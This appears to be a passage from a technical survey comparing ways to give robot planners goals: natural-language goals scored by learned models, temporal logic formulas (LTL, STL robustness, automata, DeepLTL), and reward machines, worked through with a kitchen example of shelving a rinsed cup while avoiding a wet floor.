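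Before each action, LAGO predicts five subgoals $g_1, \dots, g_5$, which correspond to 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the way to the end. The planner then predicts $H = 10$ future embeddings $\hat z_1, \dots, \hat z_{10}$ for each candidate plan and computes its cost:

$$J = \sum_{k=1}^{5} \lambda^k \left(-\tau \log \sum_{h=1}^{H} \exp\left(-\frac{\mathrm{MSE}(\hat z_h, g_k)}{\tau}\right)\right)$$

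From the inside out, the terms work as follows:

- $\mathrm{MSE}(\hat z_h, g_k)$ is the mean squared difference between the predicted embedding at step $h$ and subgoal $k$.
- The logarithm, sum and exponential together form a *soft minimum*. When $\tau$ is small, the result is close to the smallest of the ten differences, so a plan gets credit for its closest approach to the subgoal at any step.
- The temperature $\tau$ sets how much the other steps count. A larger value favours plans that stay fairly close to the subgoal throughout.
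- The factor $\lambda^k$ can give later subgoals less weight. It is usually 1, but in a cube-moving task Barbeau and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.75, which makes the fifth subgoal count about a third as much as the first.

Suppose there is one subgoal, $\lambda$ is 1, and each plan has three steps. Plan A passes close to the subgoal and moves on, so its differences from the subgoal are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.5. Plan B stays at 0.2 throughout. The planner picks the plan with the lower objective. With $\tau = 0.001$, which LAGO uses, the objective is 0.10 for A and 0.20 for B, so the planner picks A. With $\tau = 1$, it is −0.75 for A and −0.90 for B, so the planner picks B.

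The low temperature matters when the robot has to go around something. Barbeau and colleagues built a grid world called Kingdom, in which a knight has to reach a place such as the square to the left of the dragon, and stepping into water ends the attempt. At a distance of 10 steps, the success rate was 80% with $\tau = 0.01$, 10% with $\tau = 0.1$ and zero with $\tau = 0.3$. The number of subgoals also matters, since LAGO failed every time when it predicted only the final state. Nothing in the formula makes a plan reach the subgoals in the right order, so LAGO relies on predicting new subgoals after each action.

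The next table compares LAGO with the best of four image-goal planners at each distance, and with a policy that copies the demonstrations without planning. The four planners are DINO-WM, LeWorldModel and two designed for longer tasks. In TwoRoom, the agent must go through a door into another room, and in Cube, a robot arm must move a cube. The numbers are success rates in percent at five distances, from shortest to longest.

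| Environment | System | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | Best image-goal planner | 100 | 90 | 44 | 16 | 0 |
| | LAGO | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | Copying policy | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Kingdom | Best image-goal planner | 98 | 78 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| | LAGO | 100 | 97 | 84 | 39 | 8 |
| | Copying policy | 90 | 56 | 30 | 10 | 1 |
| Cube | Best image-goal planner | 86 | 43 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
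| | LAGO | 85 | 60 | 55 | 29 | 11 |
| | Copying policy | 70 | 35 | 45 | 45 | 40 |

At the shortest distance, LAGO performs about as well as the best image-goal planner. In TwoRoom, its lead grows with distance. In Kingdom and Cube, the lead is largest at the middle distance, at 69 and 46 percentage points respectively, and then shrinks as LAGO begins to fail too. These gains are mostly evidence for using subgoals rather than for using language. When Barbeau and colleagues gave DINO-WM perfect subgoals from the simulator, it also solved every TwoRoom trial, and it did slightly better than LAGO at the three longest distances in Kingdom. The copying policy beat LAGO at the two longest distances in Cube, probably because the world model predicts grasps poorly.

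LAGO also needs 10,000 expert demonstrations with written instructions, whereas the Grounded World Model needs no annotated demonstrations. LAGO's demonstrations don't have to include the robot's actions, so ordinary video could in principle serve. Because LAGO depends on these demonstrations, it may have no suitable route to predict for a new kind of chore. It handles new wording better. Barbeau and colleagues reworded 18 familiar instructions and checked whether the predicted final state matched the right task more closely than about eight alternatives. The predicted state did so for 79% of the rewordings, and for 57% of those furthest from the original. Adding 310,000 video clips with instructions but no actions raised the overall figure to 90%.

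Barbeau and colleagues also compared LAGO with vision-language models that score how well an image fits the instruction. These models had an advantage because they scored simulator images of what would really happen, while LAGO used its own predictions.

| Scorer | Kingdom, 6 steps | Scene with drawer, window and cube |
|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder | 6% | 0% |
| LIV, trained on robot videos | 9% | 13% |
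| LIV, fine-tuned on the demonstrations | 53% | 49% |
| LAGO | 97% | 55% |

The Perception Encoder also scored 0% in Li and colleagues' diagnostic, so two laboratories have now found that it fails at judging robot tasks. LAGO's lead over the fine-tuned scorer is large in Kingdom, but in the other environment it is small enough that it could be due to chance. A larger scorer, Robo-Dopamine, was too slow to test in the planner. It takes 0.45 seconds per image, so scoring one round of 300 ten-step plans one image at a time would take over 20 minutes.

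*Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (Strohm, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares words and pictures more directly. The researchers trained a small network to convert a sentence into a goal embedding for a modified LeWorldModel, without changing the world model itself. Each scene in their simulated test has both a sentence and a goal image. When the robot only had to move to a coloured zone, it succeeded in 84% of trials with the sentence and 100% with the image. When it had to push an object to the zone, a single sentence worked in only 4% of trials. One sentence for each stage of the push raised success to 25%, about as good as a single goal image. With a goal image for each of the same stages, success was 62% on the medium level and 55% on the hard one.

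### Asking questions about the predicted future

Berg, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic World Models*, take a different approach and predict no images or image embeddings. They fine-tune a vision-language model to answer yes-or-no questions about the future, given the current image and a sequence of actions. A task then consists of questions $Q_i$, the desired answers $A_i$, and weights $W_i$ for their importance. The value of an action sequence $a$ is the weighted sum of the probabilities that the model assigns to the desired answers:

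$$V(a) = \sum_i W_i \, p(A_i \mid o, a, Q_i)$$

The planner maximizes the value $V$, so the planning cost is $-V$. To have a robot push two blocks together, Berg and colleagues ask whether the blocks are touching (weight 0.8) and whether they are closer together than before (weight 0.2). The second question lets the planner distinguish between plans when none gets the blocks to touch. The full formula also uses answers from several points along the sequence, which rewards plans that succeed early.

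For the kitchen robot, the questions might be "Is the cup on the shelf?", with desired answer yes and weight 0.6, and "Did the robot touch the wet floor?", with desired answer no and weight 0.4. Suppose a plan that goes straight through the puddle gives these answers with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Its value is the weighted sum, 0.54 + 0.04 = 0.58. A plan that goes around the puddle and hasn't reached the shelf yet might have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.95, for a value of 0.50. The planner would choose the route through the puddle. A weighted sum treats the prohibition as a preference, so the owner would have to choose weights that make it strong enough to keep the robot off the wet floor.

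Berg and colleagues tested the method in two simulators. A simple policy proposed a sequence of actions, and the planner improved it by following the gradient of the value. This raised average success from 14% to 82% at pushing blocks together and from 45% to 76% at stacking cubes. For comparison, they also tested a system that generated a video frame of the future and then answered the questions from it. It averaged about 45% and 47% on the same tasks, but it was so slow that they had to limit its search.

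The researchers wrote the questions and weights by hand, which an owner would not want to do. When GPT-5.1 broke four longer tasks down into questions instead, average success was 50%, compared with 56% for the handwritten questions. So a person could type an ordinary sentence and leave the questions to a language model. The system's other limits are harder to avoid. Its training questions came from the simulator's exact record of where every object was, although tests with a Gemini model suggest that a VLM could answer about nine in ten of them correctly from images. Planning by sampling is also slow. A search with 8 rounds of 16 samples took 4.5 seconds, and the main sampling tests used 45 times as many samples.

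Other planners predict the future first and then have a VLM judge it. Li and colleagues mention FOREWARN, in which a fine-tuned VLM describes the predicted futures in words and ranks them, and VLMPC, in which a VLM assesses generated video. In *Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model* (2025), the model predicts in text how each action would change the situation. A critic scores these descriptions against the goal, and the planner picks the plan with the best score. A general-purpose judge can handle almost any instruction, but the planner also inherits the judge's mistakes (see "Whether agents pursue the words and formulas they are given").

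### Uses in 2026

Research in 2026 combines language and world models for robot arms, mobile robots, cars and video-game characters. For robot arms, *Learning to Use Imagination* (2026) describes a shift from vision-language-action models (VLAs) towards "World Action Models", which closely link the choice of actions to predictions of future camera images.

For mobile robots, Dong and colleagues collected 39,016 recorded journeys and wrote three instructions for each with the help of a vision-language model. Their world model predicts the robot's view from its actions and the instruction, and a policy learns to navigate inside these predictions. In familiar surroundings, the policy ended close enough to the recorded destination in 43% of cases, compared with 35% when the world model had trained without instructions. In unfamiliar off-road terrain, the figures were 19% and 15%. The policy succeeded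 in 47% of cases with instructions that named landmarks, 42% with short directions, and 40% with detailed descriptions of the scene, so extra detail didn't help unless it concerned the route.

*Tiresias* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) extends this work to robot arms, driving, and the games Minecraft and Counter-Strike. A policy proposes action sequences from the instruction alone, and a first ranker shortlists them. A world model then generates a video of each remaining candidate, and a second ranker compares the videos with the instruction. The system scored 63 out of 100 on familiar kinds of data and 51 on unfamiliar ones, both 9 points higher than the best rival.

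Both projects give the instruction to the world model and also use it to choose actions. The model can then make different predictions for the same actions under different instructions, and it may predict what the instruction describes instead of what the actions would cause. The tests can't rule this out because they compare the chosen actions with recordings instead of carrying the actions out.

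## The case for temporal logic formulas

A temporal logic formula has fixed rules, so a short program can check whether a trace satisfies it, and the answer is the same whoever runs the program. With a natural-language instruction, a neural network scores how well each predicted future fits the words, and nobody can list in advance which futures it will accept. Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, prefer formal languages to natural language for this reason, and add that small formulas combine into larger ones in a predictable way. Temporal logic also has operators for order and prohibition, and one version adds deadlines.

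### A task that no penalty can express

Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, argued for temporal logic in reinforcement learning with a small example that also works in the kitchen. The robot can take two routes to the shelf. The short route crosses the puddle for one step and then always reaches the shelf. The long route normally stays dry, but with probability $p$ the robot slips into the puddle and gets stuck there for good. The owner wants the best chance of reaching the shelf without touching the puddle. That chance is zero on the short route and $1-p$ on the long route, so the long route is always better.

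Now suppose the owner uses a reward of 1 for reaching the shelf and a penalty of $r$ for each step in the puddle, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.8. Counting from the first step after the choice, the short route is worth $0.8 - r$. The long route is worth $0.8(1-p) - 5pr$, because staying in the puddle forever incurs a total penalty of $r(1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + \dots) = 5r$. If $p$ is 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 makes the robot take the long route. If $p$ is 0.3, the long route is worth $0.56 - 1.5r$, so the short route is better whatever the penalty, and raising the penalty widens the gap.

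The formula for "stay dry until you reach the shelf" favours the long route for every value of $p$, so the owner can use it without measuring how slippery the floor is. The example slightly understates what rewards can do, though. Littman and colleagues attribute their formula's success to one added bit of memory, which records whether the robot has already touched the puddle. A reward that depended on this bit would penalise only the first contact and would also work.

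### Propositions and operators

The basic statements in a formula are its atomic propositions. The kitchen task needs three: *rinsed* (the robot has just finished rinsing the cup), *shelf* (the cup is on the shelf) and *wet* (the robot is on the wet floor). A labelling function takes a state and returns the set of propositions true in it. Applying it to each state in turn produces the trace. In a simulator, the labelling function can be a few lines of code that read exact positions. A real robot needs a detector, which can be wrong (see "Whether formal propositions survive learned perception").

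Linear temporal logic (LTL) combines propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and four temporal operators. In the traces below, ∅ marks a step where no proposition is true, and the last step repeats forever.

| Formula | Meaning | A trace that satisfies it | A trace that violates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| X shelf ("next") | *shelf* is true at the next step | ∅, {shelf} | {shelf}, ∅ |
| F shelf ("eventually") | *shelf* is true now or later | ∅, ∅, {shelf} | ∅, {rinsed}, ∅ |
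| G ¬wet ("always") | *wet* is false now and at every later step | ∅, {rinsed}, {shelf} | ∅, {wet}, {shelf} |
| ¬shelf U rinsed ("until") | *rinsed* becomes true at some step, and *shelf* is false at every step before that | ∅, {rinsed}, {shelf} | ∅, {shelf}, {rinsed} |

The whole chore is then one line:

$$(\neg \text{shelf}\ \mathsf{U}\ \text{rinsed}) \wedge \mathsf{F}\,\text{shelf} \wedge \mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{wet}$$

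Consider two traces of four steps each:

- **Trace 1:** ∅, {rinsed}, ∅, {shelf}. The robot finishes rinsing at the second step, and the cup wasn't on the shelf before then, so the first part is true. The cup reaches the shelf at the fourth step, so the second part is true. *Wet* never appears, so the third part is true as well, and the trace satisfies the formula.
- **Trace 2:** ∅, {shelf}, {rinsed}, {shelf}. The robot shelves the dirty cup, takes it down, rinses it and puts it back. The second and third parts are true, but *shelf* is true at the second step, before any rinsing. The first part is false, so the trace violates the formula.

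*Rinsed* has to be true at only one step, so it doesn't matter if the cup has dried by the time it reaches the shelf.

LTL describes traces that never end, so it suits a robot's patrol better than a chore. LTLf has the same operators but describes finite traces, so "always" means up to the last step and "eventually" means by the last step. "Next" is false at the last step, since no step follows. The kitchen formula works in both versions, but some formulas lose their LTL meaning in LTLf. In LTL, G F p means that p is true infinitely often, and F G p means that p eventually becomes true and stays true. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) notes that on a finite trace, both just mean that p is true at the end.

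### Signal temporal logic and robustness

Signal temporal logic (STL) replaces propositions with conditions on measured quantities, such as "the distance to the puddle is over 0.3 m", and gives the operators time limits. With the subscript [0,4], G means "at every moment of the next four seconds" and F means "at some moment in the next four seconds".

An STL formula also has a robustness, a number that is positive if a trace satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. The size of the number is the margin. A program calculates it from the inside of the formula outwards:

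- For a condition such as $d > 0.3$, the robustness at each moment is $d - 0.3$.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Always" takes the smallest value in its time window, and "eventually" takes the largest.
- "Until" looks at each moment in the window when the second condition could take over. It takes the smaller of the second condition's value at that moment and the first condition's lowest value up to then, and keeps the largest result.

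Suppose the robot must stay more than 0.3 m from the puddle and bring the cup within 0.05 m of its place on the shelf, all in four seconds. If $d$ is the distance to the puddle and $e$ is the cup's distance from its place, the formula is

$$\mathsf{G}_{[0,4]}(d > 0.3) \wedge \mathsf{F}_{[0,4]}(e < 0.05)$$

A world model might predict these distances, in metres, for three plans at one-second intervals:

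| Plan | $d$ | $e$ | "Always" part | "Eventually" part | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: goes around | 1.0, 0.6, 0.4, 0.7, 1.2 | 2.0, 1.5, 0.9, 0.4, 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| B: cuts the corner | 1.0, 0.5, 0.2, 0.6, 1.1 | 2.0, 1.3, 0.7, 0.2, 0.01 | −0.10 | 0.04 | −0.10 |
| C: makes a wide detour | 1.0, 0.8, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 2.0, 1.7, 1.3, 0.9, 0.45 | 0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 |

The planner maximizes robustness, so it picks plan A. Under the weighted sum in Semantic World Models, plan B could make up for going too near the puddle by bringing the cup slightly closer to its place, but under robustness it can't. Robustness also gives different scores to plans that all fail, so the cross-entropy method can still select the best of them to build on.

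If A is not among the candidates, however, the planner picks B over C, because coming 10 cm too close to the puddle counts as a smaller failure than leaving the cup 45 cm from its place. This can easily happen, because a plan often covers only part of a chore and no candidate gets the cup to the shelf in time.

### Scoring imagined futures with formulas

*Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, 2026) uses LTLf formulas as goals for a planner. An encoder turns an image of a grid-world game into truth degrees between 0 and 1, one for each proposition, such as "the agent is in this cell". The world model then calculates how each action would change these degrees, and the planner adjusts the actions to make the goal formula as true as possible. In one version, "always" (G) takes the lowest truth degree over the imagined steps. If *wet* has degrees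 of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, then ¬wet has 0.9, 0.7 and 0.9, and G ¬wet scores 0.7.

A new task requires only a new formula. In two games, these planners were more robust than ones that used LeWorldModel, including in situations unlike the training data. But the researchers gave their model the complete rules of each game, so it only had to learn to recognise what was in the picture, while LeWorldModel had to learn the rules too.

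Zoellner, Manganaris and Paleja (2026), in *Temporal Logic Guidance for Action-Only Diffusion Policies with World Models*, do use learned dynamics. They start with a diffusion policy, which produces a sequence of actions by starting from random numbers and removing the noise in small steps. At each step, a separate world model predicts the states that the current actions would lead to, and a program calculates the robustness of an STL formula over those states. The gradient of the robustness shows how to change the actions to satisfy the formula better:

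$$a^{k-1} = \mu(a^k, s, k) + \lambda \nabla_{a^k}\, \rho(\hat s_{1:H}) + \sigma^k \epsilon$$

Here $a^k$ is the action sequence with $k$ noise-removal steps left, $s$ is the current state, and $\mu$ is the policy's usual update. $\rho$ is the robustness of the predicted states $\hat s_{1:H}$, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction, and the last term is random noise. The policy needs no retraining.

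In the test task, a simulated robot arm had to put a can into a box. The formula required the can to stay within 5 degrees of upright: $\mathsf{G}(R_{zz} > \cos 5^\circ)$, where $R_{zz}$ is the cosine of the can's tilt. A tilt of 8.5 degrees gives a robustness of 0.989 − 0.996 = −0.007.

| Method | Average tilt | Put the can in the box | Tilted it too far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 8.5° | 100% | 84% |
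| Policy proposes several sequences, robustness picks one | 8.4° | 98% | 82% |
| Policy guided by the gradient | 1.9° | 100% | 4% |

Choosing among the policy's proposals hardly helped, probably because few of them kept the can upright. The gradient could move the actions to a better sequence that the policy rarely proposed. The evidence is 50 trials of one task with one short formula, and the formula only restricts how the robot moves the can. The policy still learns to put the can in the box through training. Long tasks remain an open problem for this method, since the world model only predicts the next few actions.

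In *STeP* (2026), Torshizi, Singh and colleagues express the whole task in the formula. A vision-language model translates the owner's instruction into STL, using a fixed list of conditions such as "grasped" and "placed". A program splits the formula into subtasks and adds every standing prohibition to each one, so the robot must avoid the puddle while it fetches, rinses and shelves the cup. For each subtask, a controller follows a planned path but deviates where doing so improves robustness. It predicts 1.6 seconds ahead with a hand-written equation for the arm's joints instead of a learned world model.

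Robustness depends on the single worst or best moment, so its gradient depends only on that moment and can change abruptly. Torshizi and colleagues therefore replace each maximum with a weighted average that strongly favours the largest values, and each minimum with one that strongly favours the smallest. With their settings, the smooth minimum of 0.10 and 0.03 is about 0.04.

If the robot breaks a requirement or misses a deadline, the vision-language model uses the requirement and the margin of failure to revise the plan. In one test, a bottle stopped a drawer from closing, and the robustness record showed that the drawer had stuck partway. The system cleared the bottle and closed the drawer in 11 of 20 trials when it had a record of the failed attempt, compared with 4 of 20 without it.

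The main test had 49 simulated tasks with added requirements, such as areas to avoid, a fixed order or a deadline. One comparison system was SmolVLA, a vision-language-action model. In the other, the vision-language model wrote a cost function directly instead of a formula.

| System | Completed the task | Broke a requirement | Completed it without breaking any |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 35% | 53% | 14% |
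| Cost function instead of formula | 27% | 55% | 20% |
| STeP | 88% | 20% | 80% |

The middle row is the better comparison, because that system shares most of STeP's parts. But it often failed even at the basic task, so the vision-language model's poorly written cost functions may explain much of the gap. STeP also read exact object positions from the simulator. On a real arm, which located objects with a camera, STeP still beat the cost-function version in all four types of task, by up to 45 percentage points. STeP remains weak on distant deadlines, because its controller can wait if it is early, but a deadline more than 1.6 seconds away does little to speed it up.

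### Tracking progress with an automaton

A formula for a long chore needs some record of which parts the robot has completed. A program can create one by converting the formula into an automaton, a machine with a few states that moves between them as new labels arrive. The kitchen formula needs four:

| Automaton state | Situation | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| $q_0$ | The cup still needs rinsing | *rinsed* leads to $q_1$; *shelf* or *wet* leads to failure |
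| $q_1$ | The cup is ready for the shelf | *shelf* leads to $q_2$; *wet* leads to failure |
| $q_2$ | The cup has been on the shelf | *wet* leads to failure |
| Failure | The robot has broken the formula | Nothing |

Trace 1 takes the automaton through $q_0$, $q_1$, $q_1$ and $q_2$. Trace 2 takes it from $q_0$ to failure at the second step. A finite trace satisfies the formula if it ends in $q_2$, the accepting state. For infinite traces, the program builds a *Büchi automaton*, which accepts a trace if it visits an accepting state infinitely often, as a trace that stays in $q_2$ forever does.

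The robot's state and the automaton's state together contain everything the agent needs to choose its next action. The agent only has to update the automaton after each step, without listing all the possible pairs of states. Converting the formula into an automaton is automatic, but the time it takes can grow doubly exponentially with the formula's length, so it may be impractical for long formulas.

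### Following unseen formulas

Many earlier methods trained a new policy for each formula. Jackermeier and Abate train one policy that can follow formulas it has never encountered, as long as they use familiar propositions. Their method, DeepLTL, works as follows:

1. During training, a program generates random sequences of things to reach and avoid, such as "reach green while avoiding blue, then reach yellow". The agent gets a reward of 1 for completing a sequence and −1 for touching something it should avoid. The sequences become longer as it improves.
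2. When someone supplies a new formula, a program converts it into an automaton and lists the paths that lead to an accepting state and keep returning to it.
3. Each path becomes a sequence of the same kind. For the kitchen formula, this would be "reach *rinsed* while avoiding *shelf* and *wet*, then reach *shelf* while avoiding *wet*".
4. The agent estimates how quickly and reliably it could complete each sequence from its current position. It follows the best one until the automaton changes state, then chooses again.

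Step 4 lets the agent consider safety before it sets off. When the formula allows the green or yellow zone but forbids blue, the agent can head for yellow if the way to green passes close to blue.

Jackermeier and Abate tested 16 complex formulas in three simulated navigation worlds. DeepLTL's success rates averaged 96%, compared with 80% and 61% for two earlier methods. In the world with coloured zones, it took roughly a third fewer steps than the better of the two. The simulator provided the correct labels throughout, so the tests measure how well the agent follows a formula when its perception is perfect.

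An earlier system, TeLoGraF, represents an STL formula as a graph and generates trajectories to satisfy it, but the graph includes the exact position of every object. *Vision-TL-Action* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the positions and keeps only the operators, time limits and object identities, so the network has to find the objects in images from several cameras. During training, an extra loss term trains it to focus on the part of the image that contains the object each condition refers to.

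The table shows the share of tasks for which at least one generated trajectory satisfied the formula. Panda is a simulated robot arm, and AntMaze is a simulated maze.

| Task | Input | One trajectory | Many trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | Images | 3% | 67% (of 1,024) |
| Panda | Exact positions | 5% | 59% (of 1,024) |
| AntMaze | Images | 44% | 96% (of 256) |
| AntMaze | Exact positions | 61% | 97% (of 256) |

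With enough attempts, images work about as well as exact positions. But the researchers checked which trajectories succeeded using the simulator's exact geometry, which a robot in a kitchen couldn't do. A robot that carried out the first trajectory it generated would almost always fail on the arm tasks. Liu and colleagues conclude that the system needs a learned component to rank the trajectories. A related system, Logic-VLA, trains a vision-language-action model to follow STL formulas (see "The case for layering formal safety constraints over a learned goal").

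### Learning from a finite number of trials

The main theoretical objection concerns agents that must learn how their environment works. For ordinary discounted rewards, researchers can prove that after a certain number of trials, the agent will probably have a policy close to the best possible. That number depends on the size of the environment and on how close and how probable the result must be. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that an LTL formula allows such a guarantee only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether it is true. "The cup is on the shelf now and at the next step" meets this condition, but the kitchen formula doesn't because it uses "eventually" and "always", which set no limit on the number of steps.

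Their proof compares two environments that look identical at first. In each, the agent has two buttons. One leads to the goal with probability $p$ and the other leads to a dead end with probability $p$; otherwise nothing happens. The second environment swaps the buttons. The task is to reach the goal eventually, and an agent that knows the right button can succeed with certainty by pressing it until it works. But until a press has some effect, the agent can only guess which environment it is in. To keep the chance of choosing badly below $\delta$, it needs at least

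$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

trials. With $\delta = 0.1$, this is 161 trials if $p$ is 0.01, about 16,000 if $p$ is 0.0001, and about 1.6 million if $p$ is one in a million. The agent doesn't know $p$, so no number of trials is enough for every environment. With discounted rewards, the problem disappears because a goal that takes a million steps to reach is worth almost nothing, and pressing the wrong button costs little.

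"Always" has the same problem. If the robot has a 0.1% chance of slipping into the puddle at each step, it will almost certainly slip eventually, so the probability of satisfying G ¬wet is zero. If it can't slip, the probability is one. A thousand dry steps don't show that the robot can't slip, because a robot with the 0.1% risk would have a 37% chance of staying dry that long.

The theorem means that no one can guarantee in advance that a certain amount of training will be enough in every environment. Agents can still learn useful behaviour without such a guarantee, as DeepLTL's results show, but it matters most when failure is dangerous.

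A guarantee becomes possible again if the designer knows the smallest probability of any possible transition in the environment. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm for agents without this knowledge. It guesses that the smallest probability is 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 and so on, and at each stage collects as much data as it would need if that guess were correct. From some stage onwards, every policy it produces is optimal, but the agent can't tell when it has reached that stage. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, notes that earlier methods with optimality guarantees need a great deal of data, and that it is unclear how to choose their settings in practice.

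The other replies change the task so that the distant future matters less. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) explains that this works because an objective is learnable if a program can calculate how many steps of a trace are enough to determine the objective's value to any desired accuracy.

The simplest change is to add a time limit. An owner who wants the cup on the shelf within ten minutes can use LTLf or STL with a fixed horizon, which restores the guarantee. Planners with world models already do something similar, since they only score a limited number of predicted steps. A time limit loses little for a chore with a natural end, but if a robot should stay out of the puddle indefinitely, the formula no longer covers what happens after the limit.

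Littman and colleagues instead let operators expire at random. If, at each step, "always" has a 1% chance of ending successfully and a robot has a 0.1% risk of slipping, the robot satisfies G ¬wet with a probability of about 0.91. A robot that can't slip satisfies it with certainty. A small error in the estimated risk now causes only a small error in the probability of satisfying the formula.

Alur and colleagues study a third option, *discounted LTL*, which gives each trace a score between 0 and 1. "Eventually p" scores $\lambda^n$ if p first becomes true at step $n$, and "always q" scores $1-\lambda^m$ if q first becomes false at step $m$. With $\lambda = 0.99$, getting the cup to the shelf scores 0.61 at step 50 and 0.13 at step 200. Staying dry until step 50 scores 0.39, and staying dry until step 500 scores 0.99. Alur and colleagues prove that agents can learn such formulas with a guarantee.

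Discounting also changes what a prohibition means, because a robot can score higher by breaking it late than by obeying it. Suppose the only way to the shelf is through the puddle. In ordinary LTL, no behaviour satisfies "eventually shelf and always not wet", so driving through the puddle gains nothing. In discounted LTL, the formula's score is the lower of its two parts' scores, and the robot does best by waiting about 69 steps and then driving through, which scores about 0.5.

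If all the operators share the same discount factor, Alur and colleagues show that a reward machine can reproduce the formula's scores exactly.

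## The case for reward machines

A reward machine is an automaton like those built from temporal logic formulas, except that it also outputs a reward each time it reads a new set of labels. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) begins its case with the fact that someone has to program an agent's reward function. The agent usually receives only the resulting numbers and has to find out by trial and error that a chore has stages. The paper proposes giving the agent the program itself, in the form of a reward machine. The agent then has the stages from the start, and the machine's current state records how far it has got.

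A reward machine can also represent how good or bad an outcome is. Shelving a dirty cup and driving through the puddle both violate the kitchen formula, and a true-or-false formula is simply false in both cases. A reward machine can give a small penalty for the first and a large one for the second. The robustness of a signal temporal logic formula is also a number, but it measures how far the robot was from a limit, which may be only weakly related to how much the owner minds.

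### The kitchen task as a machine

Toro Icarte and colleagues define a *simple reward machine* as a tuple $\langle U, u_0, F, \delta_u, \delta_r \rangle$:

- $U$ is a finite set of machine states, and $u_0$ is the one it starts in.
- $F$ is a set of terminal states, which end the task.
- $\delta_u(u, \sigma)$ gives the next machine state when the machine is in state $u$ and $\sigma$ is the set of propositions that are true.
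- $\delta_r(u, \sigma)$ gives the reward for that step.

As with formulas, a labelling function supplies $\sigma$. In the general version, $\delta_r$ returns a reward function instead of a number, so the machine can also penalize things like the force in the robot's joints. A machine with one state can express any Markov reward.

The machine for the cup needs two ordinary states, Start and Rinsed, and two terminal ones, Done and Failed. The propositions are still *rinsed*, *shelf* and *wet*.

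| Machine state | What is true at this step | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | *wet* | Failed | −1 |
| Start | *rinsed*, but not *wet* | Rinsed | 0 |
| Start | *shelf*, but neither *rinsed* nor *wet* | Failed | −0.2 |
| Start | none of the three | Start | 0 |
| Rinsed | *wet* | Failed | −1 |
| Rinsed | *shelf*, but not *wet* | Done | 1 |
| Rinsed | neither *shelf* nor *wet* | Rinsed | 0 |

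On the trace ∅, {rinsed}, ∅, {shelf}, the machine runs as follows:

| Step | True propositions | Machine state before and after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | Start, Start | 0 |
| 2 | *rinsed* | Start, Rinsed | 0 |
| 3 | none | Rinsed, Rinsed | 0 |
| 4 | *shelf* | Rinsed, Done | 1 |

The machine stops at step 4, so it wouldn't penalize the robot for crossing the puddle on its way back, whereas the formula would still forbid it. An owner who cares about the return trip could make Done a non-terminal state and add a penalty for crossing the puddle there. The machine also doesn't penalize breaking a plate, because no proposition mentions plates (see "Whether agents pursue the words and formulas they are given").

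This machine also handles the two-route example that Littman and colleagues used to argue against simple penalties. Suppose the robot has already rinsed the cup, and each step of delay again multiplies rewards by 0.8. The short route through the puddle is now worth −1, since the task ends there. The long route, with its chance $p$ of slipping, is worth $0.8(1-p) - p$, which is higher than −1 for every $p$ below 1. The machine gives the puddle penalty once and no reward after that, so getting stuck in the puddle is no worse than crossing it.

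### Making the reward Markov again

Since a dried cup can look unrinsed, no Markov reward over camera images can tell whether shelving it should earn 1 or −0.2. The solution is the same as with a formula's automaton, which is to treat the pair of environment state $s$ and machine state $u$ as a single state. If the robot takes action $a$, the probability of moving from one pair to another is

$$p'(s', u' \mid s, u, a) = \begin{cases} p(s' \mid s, a) & \text{if } u' = \delta_u(u, L(s, a, s')) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

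where $L$ is the labelling function. The kitchen determines $s'$ as it always did, and the machine's rules then fix $u'$. In the pair (dry cup in the gripper, Start), shelving the cup earns −0.2. In the pair (dry cup in the gripper, Rinsed), it earns 1. The reward depends only on the latest transition between pairs, so any standard learning algorithm works.

One such algorithm, Q-learning, estimates the long-run reward for each action in each state. With a reward machine, it makes an estimate for each action in each pair of environment state and machine state. Toro Icarte and colleagues use this version as their baseline because it tracks the machine's state but doesn't use the machine's rules.

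### Counterfactual experience

Their main method does use the rules. After each real step, the agent works out what the machine would have done if it had been in each of its other states. One real step from $s$ to $s'$ then yields a whole set of experiences to learn from:

$$\{\langle s, \bar u, a, \delta_r(\bar u, \sigma), s', \delta_u(\bar u, \sigma)\rangle : \bar u \in U\}, \qquad \sigma = L(s, a, s')$$

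Suppose the robot puts an unrinsed cup on the shelf. In the real experience, the reward machine moves from Start to Failed and gives a reward of −0.2. In the counterfactual one, it moves from Rinsed to Done and gives a reward of 1. The robot has failed the chore, but it has learned how to put a cup on the shelf, which it can use once it learns to rinse the cup first.

The extra experiences are accurate because the machine's state does not affect what the arm's actions do in the kitchen. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that Q-learning with counterfactual experience still converges to the best policy when the agent stores its estimates in a table and keeps trying every action in every state.

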